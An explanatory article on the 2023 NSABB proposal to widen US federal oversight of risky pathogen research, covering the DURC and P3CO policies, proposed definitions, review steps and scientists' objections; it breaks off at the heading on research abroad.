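# The 2023 US Proposal to Widen Oversight of Dangerous Pathogen Research

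## What rules governed risky pathogen research before 2023, and why were they reviewed?

In March 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, published *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science* (2023). The report concerns a narrow area of biology. Scientists run experiments on dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins for legitimate reasons, such as preparing for outbreaks, but these experiments could do great harm if an organism escaped or someone misused the results. The government already had special rules for this work, but the board thought they missed too much. It recommended reviewing more kinds of research, merging two separate oversight systems, telling the public more about decisions, and covering research that the federal government does not fund.

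### The board and its powers

The White House set up the NSABB in 2005, a year after the National Research Council named seven kinds of experiment that it thought needed extra scrutiny (Parker, 2023, *Statement for the Record*). Gerald Parker, a veterinarian and former commander of the US Army's infectious disease institute, chaired the board during the 2022–23 review and wrote the statement for a House subcommittee.

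The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the HHS agency that funds most federal medical research) and other interested agencies, according to the charter on the board's NIH web page. The Secretary appoints up to 25 voting members, who serve as individual experts. Federal departments, including Defense, Agriculture and State, also send nonvoting members. In January 2023 the board had 13 voting members, among them microbiologists, a bioethicist, a former White House biodefense adviser, a former Merck vaccine executive and a safety manager from the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

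The board can only make recommendations, and agencies have sometimes ignored them. In 2007 it proposed a system for reviewing dual use research. According to Parker, the government did nothing with the proposal until a public controversy forced it to act five years later.

### The 2012 and 2014 policies: a list of agents and a list of effects

In late 2011, US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. Both papers described versions of the virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. The board first recommended that the journals withhold some details. In March 2012, after reviewing revised manuscripts, it voted unanimously to recommend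 publishing one paper in full and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the other.

Epstein (2025) argues in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the episode revealed that the United States had no general policy on research that creates or enhances pathogens capable of causing pandemics. An NSABB (2016) meeting summary notes that Gerald Epstein was coordinating the government's policymaking on this research for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), so his defense of the 2017 policy described below is partly a defense of his own work.

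The government's immediate answer, in March 2012, was a policy on "dual use research of concern", or DURC. The term means legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm, whether to people, crops, animals, the environment or national security. To find such research, officials used two lists. The first had 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola and smallpox viruses, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, botulinum toxin, the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus and highly pathogenic avian influenza. It had no coronaviruses. The second list had seven experimental effects:

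- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or vaccination against it, without a clinical or agricultural justification;
- making it resistant to useful drugs and other countermeasures, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible to it;
- recreating a listed agent that is extinct or eradicated.

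A project required review only if it involved an item from each list. Reviewers then judged whether it met the definition of DURC. If it did, the funding agency weighed the risks and benefits, examined a plan for reducing the risks, and could refuse to fund the project. The policy did not cover computer modeling or work that used only genes from the listed agents.

The 2012 policy set duties for federal funders. In September 2014, OSTP released a companion policy that set duties for universities and other research institutions and gave them a year to prepare. It also covered some privately funded work, because an institution that received federal life-science funding had to review its projects on the 15 agents regardless of who funded them.

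This system would have covered the H5N1 experiments, since the virus was on one list and greater transmissibility was on the other. But as Epstein points out, it didn't hold research that could start a pandemic to a higher standard than research whose worst possible outcome was far less severe.

### The 2017 policy: no list

HHS began stricter reviews in February 2013 with a framework that covered only certain H5N1 research. Its funding agencies could no longer approve the most worrying proposals by themselves. Later policies on pandemic-capable pathogens kept the same three features: a trigger (the definition of which research needs extra review), a set of principles that the research should satisfy, and a decision by officials above the agency that wanted to fund it.

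In 2014 federal laboratories disclosed that staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria in place of inactivated samples, found smallpox vials that should have been gone for decades, and contaminated a mild bird flu strain with H5N1. None of these incidents involved an engineered pandemic pathogen, but they made assurances about laboratory safety harder to accept. One group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, called for curtailing the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included the leaders of both H5N1 studies, responded that the work was essential and could be done safely, and that its benefits were too unpredictable to weigh accurately against its risks.

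In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more pathogenic or more transmissible among mammals through the air. It called this "gain-of-function" research. The term caused trouble for years because biologists use it for any change that gives an organism new or stronger properties, and most such work is routine.

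Officials asked the NSABB what should replace the pause. In its May 2016 report, the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research, which it labeled "gain-of-function research of concern", needed extra oversight. It recommended that a multidisciplinary group review proposals for such research before funding. It also dropped the list of pathogens and defined the subset by what an experiment would produce, regardless of the starting organism. Epstein calls this a significant advance, since a list can cover only the threats that its writers already have in mind.

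In January 2017, OSTP turned most of this into government-wide guidance called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight, or P3CO. HHS issued its own version that December, which ended the pause for its agencies. No other department issued one, so the pause formally remained in force outside HHS.

The guidance defined a potential pandemic pathogen (PPP) by two tests, and a pathogen had to meet both:

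1. It is "likely highly transmissible" and could probably spread widely among people without anyone being able to control it.
2. It is "likely highly virulent" and would probably cause substantial illness or death in people. (Virulence is the severity of the disease that a pathogen causes.)

An *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP) was a PPP that resulted from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. The starting pathogen did not have to be a PPP or even have infected humans, though many readers thought it had to be a PPP already. Research needed extra review if officials "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an ePPP.

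Some researchers objected to that standard because nobody can know an experiment's result in advance, and if they could, there would be no reason to run it. They are right that the result can't be certain, but a rule meant to stop an unacceptably dangerous experiment has to rely on a forecast because it must apply before the experiment is run.

OSTP did not count natural pathogens as enhanced, however dangerous. It also excluded pathogens that scientists modified during surveillance (sampling and sequencing what is circulating) or while developing and producing vaccines. These exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work went further than the advisory board's 2016 advice, which said such work would *generally* not need review but that any study generating a pathogen with both properties would.

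### How department-level review worked

After 2017, NIH first put grant proposals through ordinary scientific peer review. If a proposal scored well and NIH staff reasonably anticipated that the research would involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP), they referred it to HHS, where a multidisciplinary group assessed it before NIH released any money. The referral was meant to make the assessment independent, since an agency that wants to fund a project is poorly placed to judge whether it is too dangerous.

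The group applied eight criteria, including whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic, whether the potential benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well, and whether the laboratory had shown that it could do the work safely and respond to an accident. NIH could not fund research that the group rejected, but it could choose whether to fund research that the group approved. OSTP had written that projects should "satisfy" all eight criteria, whereas HHS wrote that its reviewers would "consider" them. Epstein reads the HHS wording as allowing reviewers to trade one criterion off against another, though he adds that nobody outside knows whether the difference ever affected a decision.

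The HHS group saw only the proposals that NIH staff decided met the definition and referred to it, and by January 2023 it had evaluated only three projects. Unlike the DURC policies, the P3CO policy gave researchers and their institutions no formal role in identifying ePPP research and set no deadlines for review. It also applied only to federally funded work.

### The Wuhan grant and the meaning of "gain-of-function"

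After COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, this discretion became a national controversy. NIH had funded a bat coronavirus project, conducted partly at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in which researchers made and tested engineered viruses. The original grant dated from the years of the funding pause, and NIH renewed it after the P3CO policy took effect. Both times, NIH decided that the restrictions did not apply, but it required the researchers to stop work and notify the agency if an engineered virus grew more than ten times as well as the unmodified one.

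At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Epstein attributes this disagreement to their different definitions of the term. Paul meant research that strengthens a virus's harmful properties, and he was right under that definition. Fauci meant research that required P3CO review, and NIH had determined that the Wuhan research did not require it.

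It is harder to say whether NIH's determination was correct. Epstein thinks applying the trigger required so much subjective judgment that NIH was "within its rights". But Parker calls some of the Wuhan work unnecessarily dangerous and says NIH should have alerted higher authorities once it recognized gain-of-function research of concern there. These positions are partly compatible, because an agency can stay within a loosely worded rule and still use poor judgment. In either case, the rule's wording needed review.

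The dispute over the grant is separate from the question of where the pandemic came from. Many virologists think the virus passed from animals to people at a Wuhan market, while others suspect a laboratory accident. There is no definitive evidence for either explanation. NIH maintains that the viruses in the project it funded were too genetically different to have given rise to the one that causes COVID-19.

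### The review, 2020 to 2023

The first request for a review came before the Wuhan controversy. OSTP's 2017 guidance had called for a later assessment of how the policy was working. HHS had also drawn complaints by approving new ePPP experiments without telling the public, as *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* recounted shortly before the board met. In January 2020, HHS asked the NSABB to advise on balancing security against openness about ePPP research and to evaluate the DURC policies. Within weeks, the pandemic was taking up the members' working time, and the board put the review aside.

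It met again on February 28, 2022, to receive a wider assignment in two phases. Phase 1 covered the whole P3CO policy, including its scope, transparency and treatment of research abroad. Phase 2 covered the DURC policies, including whether to keep a fixed list of agents and whether to merge the two systems. Interest in the rules probably revived for at least two reasons. Epstein credits the attention to Wuhan, while a White House official at the meeting spoke more generally of what COVID-19 had shown about the damage a biological event can do.

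Pamela Silver, a Harvard biochemist on the board, asked whether it would examine how agencies had approved particular grants. Parker replied that it would assess policies, not individual grants, according to the meeting's minutes (NSABB, 2022). The board's report is therefore not a judgment on the Wuhan project.

The board split the work between two groups. Parker and Syra Madad, who runs the special pathogens program of New York City's public hospitals, led the P3CO group, and the immunologist Dennis Metzger led the DURC group. NIH held public listening sessions in April and June 2022, and the groups also heard from researchers, university compliance staff, security experts, scientific societies and publishers.

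The P3CO group showed its preliminary findings on September 21, 2022. At that stage it was fairly gentle about the exemptions. In the NSABB's *Preliminary Draft Findings & Recommendations*, it suggested that the government "reconsider" them. Four months later the wording was "remove". The full draft, with 13 findings and 13 recommendations, reached the board on January 20, 2023, according to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity advisers endorse tighter pathogen research reviews and recommendations*, a brief from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service. (In the same month the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, published its own criticisms of HHS oversight.)

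A week later, on January 27, the board discussed the draft at an online meeting of just over two hours. Before the debate, members heard from virologists who feared delays and from biosecurity specialists who mostly wanted the changes, though one thought the new scope too broad. Some members also had doubts. Mark Denison, a pediatrician and microbiologist at Vanderbilt University, warned that the draft might reach too far, grouped surveillance and vaccine discovery with gain-of-function work, and had no quick way to release harmless projects from review. The 12 members present nonetheless voted unanimously to accept the draft with modifications. An NIH official had explained beforehand that the modifications would clarify the report without altering its "spirit and intent".

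The modifications were modest. Parker singled out two, as the NSABB (2023) recorded in the minutes:

- The report would stress "bottom-up" review, in which investigators and their institutions take the first step in identifying research of concern and federal officials supply guidance from above. Members hoped this would calm fears of long federal delays.
- The board could combine recommendation 7, on US-funded research abroad, with recommendation 12, on domestic research whatever its source of funding.

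Members also discussed moving a simplified road map of the whole process from the end of the presentation to before the other recommendations. Denison's worry about the definition's breadth did not lead to a narrower one.

NIH posted the final report on March 6, 2023, and sent it to the HHS Secretary (NIH, *Statement on the Final Report of the National Science Advisory Board*, 2023). Parker counts 12 recommendations in it, one fewer than in the draft, which fits the merger. Any new policy would have to come from the government, chiefly from OSTP. In the PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022, Congress had directed OSTP to establish or update federal rules for this research.

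## Which experiments would the report have added to federal review?

The board proposed widening both oversight systems. The P3CO policy had no list of pathogens, so the board recommended loosening its definition of a potential pandemic pathogen (PPP) and removing its exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. The board also wanted to drop the DURC policies' fixed list of 15 agents and toxins.

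### A looser definition of a pandemic pathogen

The 2017 policy told officials to look only for pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The board thought this could lead them to overlook experiments that might still cause a pandemic. The obvious example was the virus that causes COVID-19, which Epstein describes as highly transmissible but only modestly virulent. Parker told the House subcommittee that the new criteria describe viruses like it.

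| Test | 2017 policy | 2023 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Likely highly transmissible, and likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people | The same, but "moderately or highly" transmissible |
| Harm | Likely highly virulent, and likely to cause significant illness or death in people | The same, but "moderately or highly" virulent |
| Threat | No separate test | Likely to pose a severe threat to public health, to the working of health systems or to national security |
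| Tests a pathogen must meet | Spread and harm | Spread "and/or" harm, and also threat |

Sources disagree about the last row. The draft that the NSABB (2023) discussed in January joined the first two tests with "and/or", but Epstein reads the final report as requiring both. The board probably adopted "and/or", because two official restatements of the final recommendation use it: OSTP's request for public comments in the Federal Register (2023) that September, and Parker's testimony a month later.

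Suppose researchers want to modify an animal virus, and experts expect the new version to spread easily among people but kill only one in 500 of those it infects. Under the 2017 policy, the modified virus would meet the first test but probably fail the second, so NIH could fund the project without referring it to HHS. But if the virus escaped and infected 100 million people, it would kill 200,000 of them.

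The virus would meet the proposal's spread test and, because of its toll, the threat test. Under the "and/or" wording, meeting both tests is enough to require review. On Epstein's reading, the virus would also have to be moderately virulent and likely to cause significant illness or death. It probably would be, since illness counts as well as death. An equally contagious virus that caused only a runny nose would not need review on either reading, because it would not pose a severe threat.

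The two readings differ when a pathogen has one dangerous property but not the other. If an experiment made a pathogen much deadlier but no more contagious, the result could qualify under "and/or" if it still posed a severe threat. That is an odd outcome for a definition of a *pandemic* pathogen. The NSABB group's preliminary draft of September 2022 had described the gap as the opposite case, pathogens that spread widely but fall short of "highly virulent". But at least some supporters read the January draft this way and approved. In the Center for Health Security's *Response to the NSABB Document* (2023), three members of that Johns Hopkins group and scientists from Harvard and Stanford praised the board for including less transmissible pathogens with higher virulence.

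They objected to the threat test, which was new in the January draft, because it would make a government program manager judge the severity of the threat at the outset. They thought that judgment belonged to the department-level reviewers at the end. This is a fair complaint about the order of review. But Epstein suggests that the board may have added the test partly to offset the broader wording elsewhere, and with "and/or" in the text, the test is the main limit on which experiments are covered. Without it, any experiment expected to strengthen a moderately virulent human pathogen might need department-level review.

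The bigger weakness is that the new terms were vague. Six months after the final report, OSTP was still asking the public how to clarify "moderately virulent" and "moderately transmissible", and whether to limit the transmissibility test to pathogens that spread between people through the respiratory route.

### Surveillance and vaccine work

The board found that oversight should depend on the pathogen that research might produce, not on the purpose or method of the research. It therefore recommended removing the "blanket exclusions" for surveillance and for vaccine development and production. In their place, it proposed urgent department-level reviews for enhanced-pathogen research critical to public health or national security, but it set no deadline for these reviews.

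Ending the exemption for surveillance and vaccine projects would not have brought all of them under review. Most surveillance would have stayed outside the policy because collecting and sequencing a virus does not enhance it. The change would have mattered only for projects that were also expected to produce an enhanced PPP.

Seven microbiologists criticized the January draft in *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined* (Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues, 2023). They asked whether surveillance and vaccine development could have moved as fast as they did in the first year of COVID-19 under the proposed rules, and they worried about the effect on yearly updates to influenza vaccines. They argued that even an expedited review takes time, and that surveillance is of little use if it lags behind an outbreak.

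Seema Lakdawala, an Emory University virologist and one of the seven, had similarly said at the board's January meeting that the systems tracking H5N1 bird flu were already overtaxed and that more regulatory review would impede them (NSABB, *Meeting Minutes*, 2023). Jeremy Kamil of Louisiana State University also urged great caution about this recommendation, because the largest new viral threats come from nature and countries need good surveillance to spot them.

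Epstein accepts that surveillance and vaccine research are worthy aims but says they are "not infinitely so". He says researchers who would create a pandemic-capable pathogen for either purpose should have to show that the risk is justified. He also thinks that any emergency serious enough to demand such an experiment should get senior officials to review it quickly.

That answers the objection for the rare dangerous experiment, but less fully for the ordinary project, whose staff would have to show that the rules didn't cover their work before they could continue. Lowen and colleagues asked that the government at least define which surveillance and vaccine activities would need review. The board could have granted this without restoring the exemption.

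### DURC without the list

The board would have kept the seven experimental effects in the DURC policies but dropped the list of 15 agents. Work with any human, animal or plant pathogen, toxin or agent would have needed review if researchers could reasonably anticipate one of the seven effects. The board left out computational research for the time being. It found that the existing policies had achieved their original intent but covered only a small fraction of the life sciences, and that a list of agents is slow to adapt. Some institutions were already voluntarily reviewing all their pathogen research, though this added work, especially for those with large portfolios.

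The proposal would have greatly expanded review. For example, the old policies did not apply to a laboratory studying how a common hospital bacterium becomes resistant to an antibiotic, because the bacterium isn't among the 15 agents. Under the proposal, the laboratory would have needed a review if it expected to produce a newly resistant strain, because resistance to useful drugs is one of the seven effects. The reviewers might well have decided that the work was not DURC.

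OSTP later raised a narrower option in its request for comments. The rule could cover the human pathogens and toxins that the government already regulates as "select agents", pathogens in the two highest of NIH's four risk groups, or experiments that require high-containment laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023) describes those two risk groups as agents that cause serious or lethal human disease. Such a rule would cover many more than the 15 agents but still exclude much routine microbiology.

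The board also wanted to delete the words "directly misapplied" from the definition of DURC. It thought the phrase could keep reviewers from identifying research that posed a significant threat, "whether deliberate or accidental in nature". The DURC policies had dealt with the misuse of results, so the deletion would have allowed them to cover accidents too. Lowen and colleagues agreed with this change. They also did not object in principle to uniform oversight of all pathogens, but doubted that anyone could carry it out without disrupting research.

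The board's proposal for animal and plant diseases was more tentative. It thought P3CO was right to concentrate on human disease, but noted that no similar system covered experiments that enhance livestock or crop pathogens. It asked the government to consider parallel rules for enhanced pathogens that could severely threaten human health, food supplies, the economy or national security through their effects on animals or plants. Lowen and colleagues wanted "pathogen" defined first, since microbes live in and on nearly everything.

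### Had the old rules missed anything?

HHS had reviewed three projects under the P3CO policy by January 2023 and reviewed a fourth in 2024, and Epstein describes the outcomes. The first two had been waiting since the funding pause, and HHS approved both with changes meant to increase their benefits and reduce their risks. The third, submitted in 2019, received money only for the parts that did not involve enhanced PPPs. HHS turned down the fourth, which consisted mainly of work with enhanced PPPs. Because every review changed or stopped something, it is more worrying if other projects should have been reviewed but were not.

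As Parker told the subcommittee, nobody knows how many should have gone to federal review. Epstein says the low count surprised people who had helped write the policy. He contrasts it with a 2024 survey in which David Gillum and colleagues asked biosafety professionals whether their institutions conducted research "that may generate" enhanced PPPs. Of the 361 who answered, 63, or about one in six, said yes. Some may have worked at the same institution, but Epstein thinks the answers probably represent many tens of institutions.

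He offers two explanations and finds neither reassuring. The respondents may have thought the category was much broader than it is, or the policy may have been missing most of the research it was supposed to cover. The question's wording partly supports the first, because "may generate" is a lower bar than "reasonably anticipated to create". Some of the research may also have had no federal funding, which would have put it outside the policy. Even so, the gap between tens of institutions and four projects is hard to explain by wording alone.

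The Center for Health Security's letter cited experiments on mpox and on recombinant versions of the COVID-19 virus that researchers carried out while the policy was in force. Some experts considered these experiments enhanced-PPP work, but HHS did not review them under the policy. The letter's signers took this as evidence that the guidelines were inadequate. It is certainly evidence that experts disagreed about what the guidelines meant. An official could defensibly have decided that a modified COVID-19 virus was not "likely *highly* virulent", and the board's new definition would have made that decision harder to defend.

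A wider definition would not help if officials were applying the existing one inconsistently. According to the Federal Register notice, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that HHS's funding agencies develop and document a standard for "reasonably anticipated", so that they would identify research for review consistently. The policy had been running for five years by then. The Congressional Research Service lists three themes shared by the GAO and NSABB reports: clearer language and standards for identifying research, more openness about reviews, and oversight of privately funded work.

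### Forecasts and delays

The board kept "reasonably anticipated" in its new trigger, and for many virologists this was the main problem. Lowen and colleagues called the phrase vague and subjective and doubted that anyone could make the forecasts it required. Scientists only partly understand what makes even the best-studied pathogens contagious or virulent. Much of what they know comes from laboratory models, which can be poor guides to how a pathogen will behave in a human population. Lakdawala told the board much the same. Gigi Gronvall, a senior scientist at the Johns Hopkins center, said the standard assumed an unrealistic amount of knowledge and the proposed scope was too broad. The center's director, Tom Inglesby, spoke in favor of the new definition at the same meeting.

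Epstein replied that the only alternative to reasonably anticipating a result is to "unreasonably anticipate" it. The critics' own proposal also depends on forecasts. Lowen and colleagues suggested that research should proceed without federal approval if local reviewers found that it fell outside seven listed categories, and those reviewers would have to judge an experiment before it was run.

Their complaint about consistency is stronger. The DURC list gave institutions something definite to check, and without it two competent committees could look at the same proposal and reach different answers. GAO wanted a written standard for much the same reason. (OSTP eventually supplied a definition in 2024, based on whether experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood".)

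The other main objection was that harmless work would be held up in review. Lowen and colleagues gave the example of pathogens that lose virulence in the laboratory, because the routine work needed to preserve it might count as enhancing it. That reading seems strained, since the resulting pathogen would still have to pose a severe threat. But they also noted that virulence is always relative to another strain, and the proposed definition did not specify one.

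They also predicted that unnecessary review would slow most microbiology research in the United States. Felicia Goodrum of the University of Arizona, another of the seven, told the board that the existing system was highly effective and that more oversight could delay or prevent research, especially by young scientists. Kamil feared delays to new antiviral drugs. In their *New York Times* report on the meeting, Zimmer and Mueller (2023) noted that 150 virologists had just published a similar warning about needless burdens.

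Mark Denison, a board member who had warned that the draft might reach too far, agreed that the DURC list left out dangerous pathogens. But he wanted a process that could examine individual experiments of concern instead of whole research programs.

Two of his colleagues pointed to the plan for bottom-up review, in which scientists would do the first sorting. Dennis Metzger, who had led the DURC group, added that the proposed federal office was meant to help reduce risks, not ban experiments. Rachel Levinson, a research administrator at Arizona State University, argued that starting with the people who knew the experiments best would speed up the whole process, even with a scope far beyond 15 agents. This is plausible for projects that are easy to rule out, but it would not help borderline projects that still needed federal review, and a vaguer definition would create more of them.

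The plan had some support among microbiologists. The American Society for Microbiology supported the board's work on the two policies in *ASM Commends NSABB's Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework* (2023), a statement released a week before the vote. Parker says the society initially urged the government to adopt the recommendations swiftly. Even Lowen and colleagues, who published their response a month later in *mBio*, one of the society's journals, agreed with many of the recommendations.

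Supporters of the wider scope also thought the debate gave too much weight to researchers' time. In an October 2023 reply to OSTP, the Center for Health Security (2023) argued that a pandemic could harm every American, and that the public had not consented to the risk and most people had not heard about it. The center had earlier warned in a letter to the board that the draft might still leave too many loopholes.

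Neither side could say how many projects the new rules would add to federal review. The Congressional Research Service drew a diagram of the proposed expansion in September 2023 but cautioned that it was not an estimate of the real increase. Levinson had asked in January for a study of how any new policy would affect institutions and funding agencies. Kenneth Bernard, the former White House biodefense adviser on the board, wanted a period in which the government could change whatever did not work.

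## Who would have done the reviewing, and would private laboratories have been covered?

Scientists and their institutions would have made the first decisions, and federal officials would have reviewed the projects that looked most dangerous. This would have reversed the 2017 policy on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (ePPPs), under which NIH staff made the first decisions. The board also wanted the new process to cover work without federal funding, which was harder because the policies it was revising were mostly conditions of that funding.

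### One process instead of two

In the January 2023 draft, the NSABB working groups proposed a single path for ePPP research and dual use research of concern (DURC):

1. The investigator checks whether a project directly involves a pathogen, toxin or other agent, and whether any of the seven experimental effects is a reasonable expectation. If not, the review ends there.
2. The institution reviews any project that meets this test and notifies the federal funder if the work raises significant concerns. The grant application also discloses whether the investigator expects any of the seven effects.
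3. The funding agency does its own review, giving priority to projects that institutions have flagged.
4. If a project might create, transfer or use an ePPP, it goes up to a department-level group, which weighs the risks and benefits before the agency can fund it.
5. While the research runs, the investigator and the institution watch for unexpected results and report any that could change the earlier assessment.

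A laboratory that expected to produce an antibiotic-resistant strain of a common hospital bacterium would meet the test in step 1. Its university would review the project, and the funder might ask for a plan to reduce the risks. The project would probably need no higher review, since such a strain is unlikely to start a pandemic.

Under the existing rules, one project could go through two unconnected assessments. If a university wanted to make H5N1 bird flu more transmissible, its own committee had to examine the work under the DURC policies. After peer review, NIH staff separately assessed whether the work involved an ePPP. The university committee had no defined role in this second assessment, even though it had already studied the work. The board wanted one initial screening to serve both purposes.

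Merging the two policies was among the draft's least controversial ideas. Mark Denison, the board member who worried most about overreach, called their separation artificial and said that two processes could overwhelm young investigators. Anice Lowen, whose *mBio* article criticized much of the draft, also supported a merger in a letter to the board. As Epstein notes, the board had also recommended a merger in 2016, but the government did not accept it.

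After a merger, a possible ePPP project would still have had to go through the institution, the funding agency and the department, so review would not have been quick. The board wanted the government to set standards for review times, both in emergencies and otherwise, but suggested no figures.

The draft also proposed a federal office to help investigators and institutions work out whether a project involved an ePPP, so that similar projects would get similar answers. Dennis Metzger expected the office to advise institutional biosafety committees, the local panels that already review genetic engineering work. Some supporters seem to have imagined a larger role than the one in the draft. Tom Inglesby and four colleagues praised the board for proposing an office "to run this oversight and evaluation process".

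### Could institutions do the job?

According to the NSABB minutes of January 27, 2023, board member Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, had reservations about leaving so much oversight to institutions when the harm from an accident would not stay local. He thought federal review would reassure the public about research done in its name. Parker thought researchers and institutions understood the risks of their own work best, and compared local review to the committees that already oversee animal experiments and research on human volunteers.

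Outside critics were blunter. NSABB's *Compiled Written Public Comments to the National Science Advisory Board on Biosecurity* (2023) includes a letter written in December 2022, before the full draft appeared, by the Rutgers bioethicist Nir Eyal and five co-writers, with ten further signatories, including the philosopher Peter Singer. They argued that investigators should have no say in decisions about reviewing their own studies, just as clinical researchers do not review their own trials. They also thought that the committees for human research lacked the expertise to assess a small chance of enormous harm. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan microbiologist and one of the NSABB's original members, also doubted that many institutions had the right expertise. He thought some central review body would be necessary, though he admitted that it would slow things down.

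Department-level review addresses London's worry for the projects that reach it. But a project that an investigator wrongly cleared in step 1 might never reach it, and federal funders would concentrate on projects that institutions had flagged. To keep institutions diligent, the board suggested better training, sharing of good practice and new questions on grant forms. These measures would help a conscientious university that found the rules confusing, but would do much less about one that did not want to delay a large grant.

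Inglesby and his colleagues also complained that the draft did not make clear who decides, and at what stage, that a proposal needs department-level review. That was a serious omission. Eyal's group, citing reporting in *Science*, counted at least 11 studies since 2017 that appeared to qualify for this review, of which officials had sent only three to the HHS reviewers.

Institutions could also be too cautious. Richard Webby, an influenza researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, feared that local committees, unsure what the rules covered, would halt harmless surveillance work. He was not worried about experiments that clearly needed more review. The board's support office would have been useful to unsure committees, provided it answered quickly.

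### Who would pay?

Institutions told the board that they found the DURC policies manageable, but the new first step would have applied to every pathogen, not just the 15 listed agents. Christopher Brooke, a virologist at the University of Illinois, pointed out that one of the seven effects, a change in the hosts or tissues that an agent infects, could apply to almost any experiment in which a virus grows outside its natural host. Laboratories routinely grow human viruses in animal cells, so on Brooke's reading, many low-risk projects would have needed at least an institutional review.

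David Gillum, then chief safety officer at Arizona State University, asked the board how much extra work it expected, what each institution would have to spend and whether the government would help. The draft had no estimates, but it called for "adequate technical and financial assistance", and board member Kenneth Bernard told the January meeting that funding for local oversight bodies was mandatory. Parker added that the plan would need significant training and time to take effect. But the board had no money to give, so an agency could have adopted the new duties and left universities to pay for them.

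Eyal's group suggested limiting the burden by sorting projects into tiers and saving the most demanding review for the riskiest. The board accepted the principle that review should match the risk, but it did not design tiers beyond the step up to department-level review.

### What a project would have had to show

The board thought the department-level review was sound overall but wanted to rewrite two of its eight criteria:

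| Criterion | 2017 policy | January 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Safer alternatives | No feasible, equally effective method could address the same question with less risk | No feasible, scientifically sound method could obtain the same benefits with less risk |
| Risks and benefits | The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks | The project has eliminated risks that are not needed to answer an important scientific question, and the potential benefits to society justify the rest |

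Epstein calls these changes minor and non-substantive, but the first could have mattered more. Suppose researchers want to enhance a virus to learn something useful for vaccine design. Under the 2017 wording, a safer project counts as an alternative only if it answers the same question equally well. Under the board's wording, reviewers could reject the experiment if a safer project on a different question would help vaccine designers just as much.

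The board said the changes were for consistency with the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote in the 1970s to set out ethical principles for research on human subjects. The report became the template for the federal rules on such research. Under its principles, researchers first remove unnecessary risks and then ask whether the benefits justify the remaining ones.

Imperiale thought the comparison ill advised because basic laboratory work is very different from research on people. He also objected that researchers often cannot eliminate all risks, but the board had asked them to remove only the *unnecessary* ones. His first point has more force, because volunteers in a medical study can consent to its risks and the public cannot consent to a laboratory accident. But Eyal's group drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They wrote that federal research ethics rules protect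 the people who take part in a study and do almost nothing for the millions of bystanders whom an escaped pathogen might infect. If anything, this is a reason for a stricter test than Belmont's.

Neither version of the criteria settled what counts as a benefit. Inglesby and his colleagues wanted reviewers to separate practical benefits from unsupported claims. Six researchers, five of them in Japan and Britain, went further and proposed a moratorium, arguing that ePPP experiments had contributed little to forecasting outbreaks or choosing vaccine strains. Jeremy Kamil, the Louisiana State virologist, countered that researchers had warned in a 2015 study, which used what he called "gain of function" approaches, that SARS-like coronaviruses in bats could infect people. He suggested that the COVID-19 pandemic might never have happened if governments had acted on the warning. They did not, which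 shows how hard it is for a reviewer to credit a project with benefits that depend on what others do later.

### Publication

By the time the board saw the two H5N1 papers in 2011, the experiments were over and the only remaining question was what to publish. The board wanted to avoid repeating this. It found that scientists can share most DURC findings responsibly if someone identifies the risks early and plans when, where and how to release the results. Control is much harder at the publication stage, particularly since researchers now post papers online before journals review them.

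The board therefore asked the government to work with scientific societies, publishers and editors on more uniform policies for spotting risky material, and to share good practice for handling it. Many journals already had such policies, but the DURC rules placed no duties on journals, and the board did not propose a legal power to block papers. Inglesby's group wanted more detail on what "responsible communication" required. It also wanted the ePPP rules to cover genetic sequence information, because someone could misuse it without entering the laboratory that produced it.

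### What the public would have learned

The board was fairly satisfied with how HHS reviewed ePPP projects in private. It thought the review group had the right expertise, protected sensitive personal and proprietary information, and could discuss national security matters freely. But outsiders had little basis for trusting the result. At the January meeting, members discussed why some people believed that officials made these decisions in secret. They thought the belief was inaccurate but understandable, since HHS announced decisions after the fact and withheld names from the related records.

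HHS already posted the outcomes of its reviews on a website. The board asked it to add a summary of the "key determinants" behind each funding decision, and also asked for more openness in local reviews. The board did not propose opening the meetings or releasing the confidential information that HHS was protecting.

Among the critics, Inglesby's group proposed publishing each risk-benefit assessment, along with any dissenting views, before the research began. Eyal's group proposed publishing the deliberations, the reviewers' names and their conflict-of-interest statements, and putting members of the public on the panel. A summary released after the decision would have helped people judge whether HHS was applying its criteria consistently, but it would have come too late for an outside scientist to suggest a safer method.

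### Research abroad

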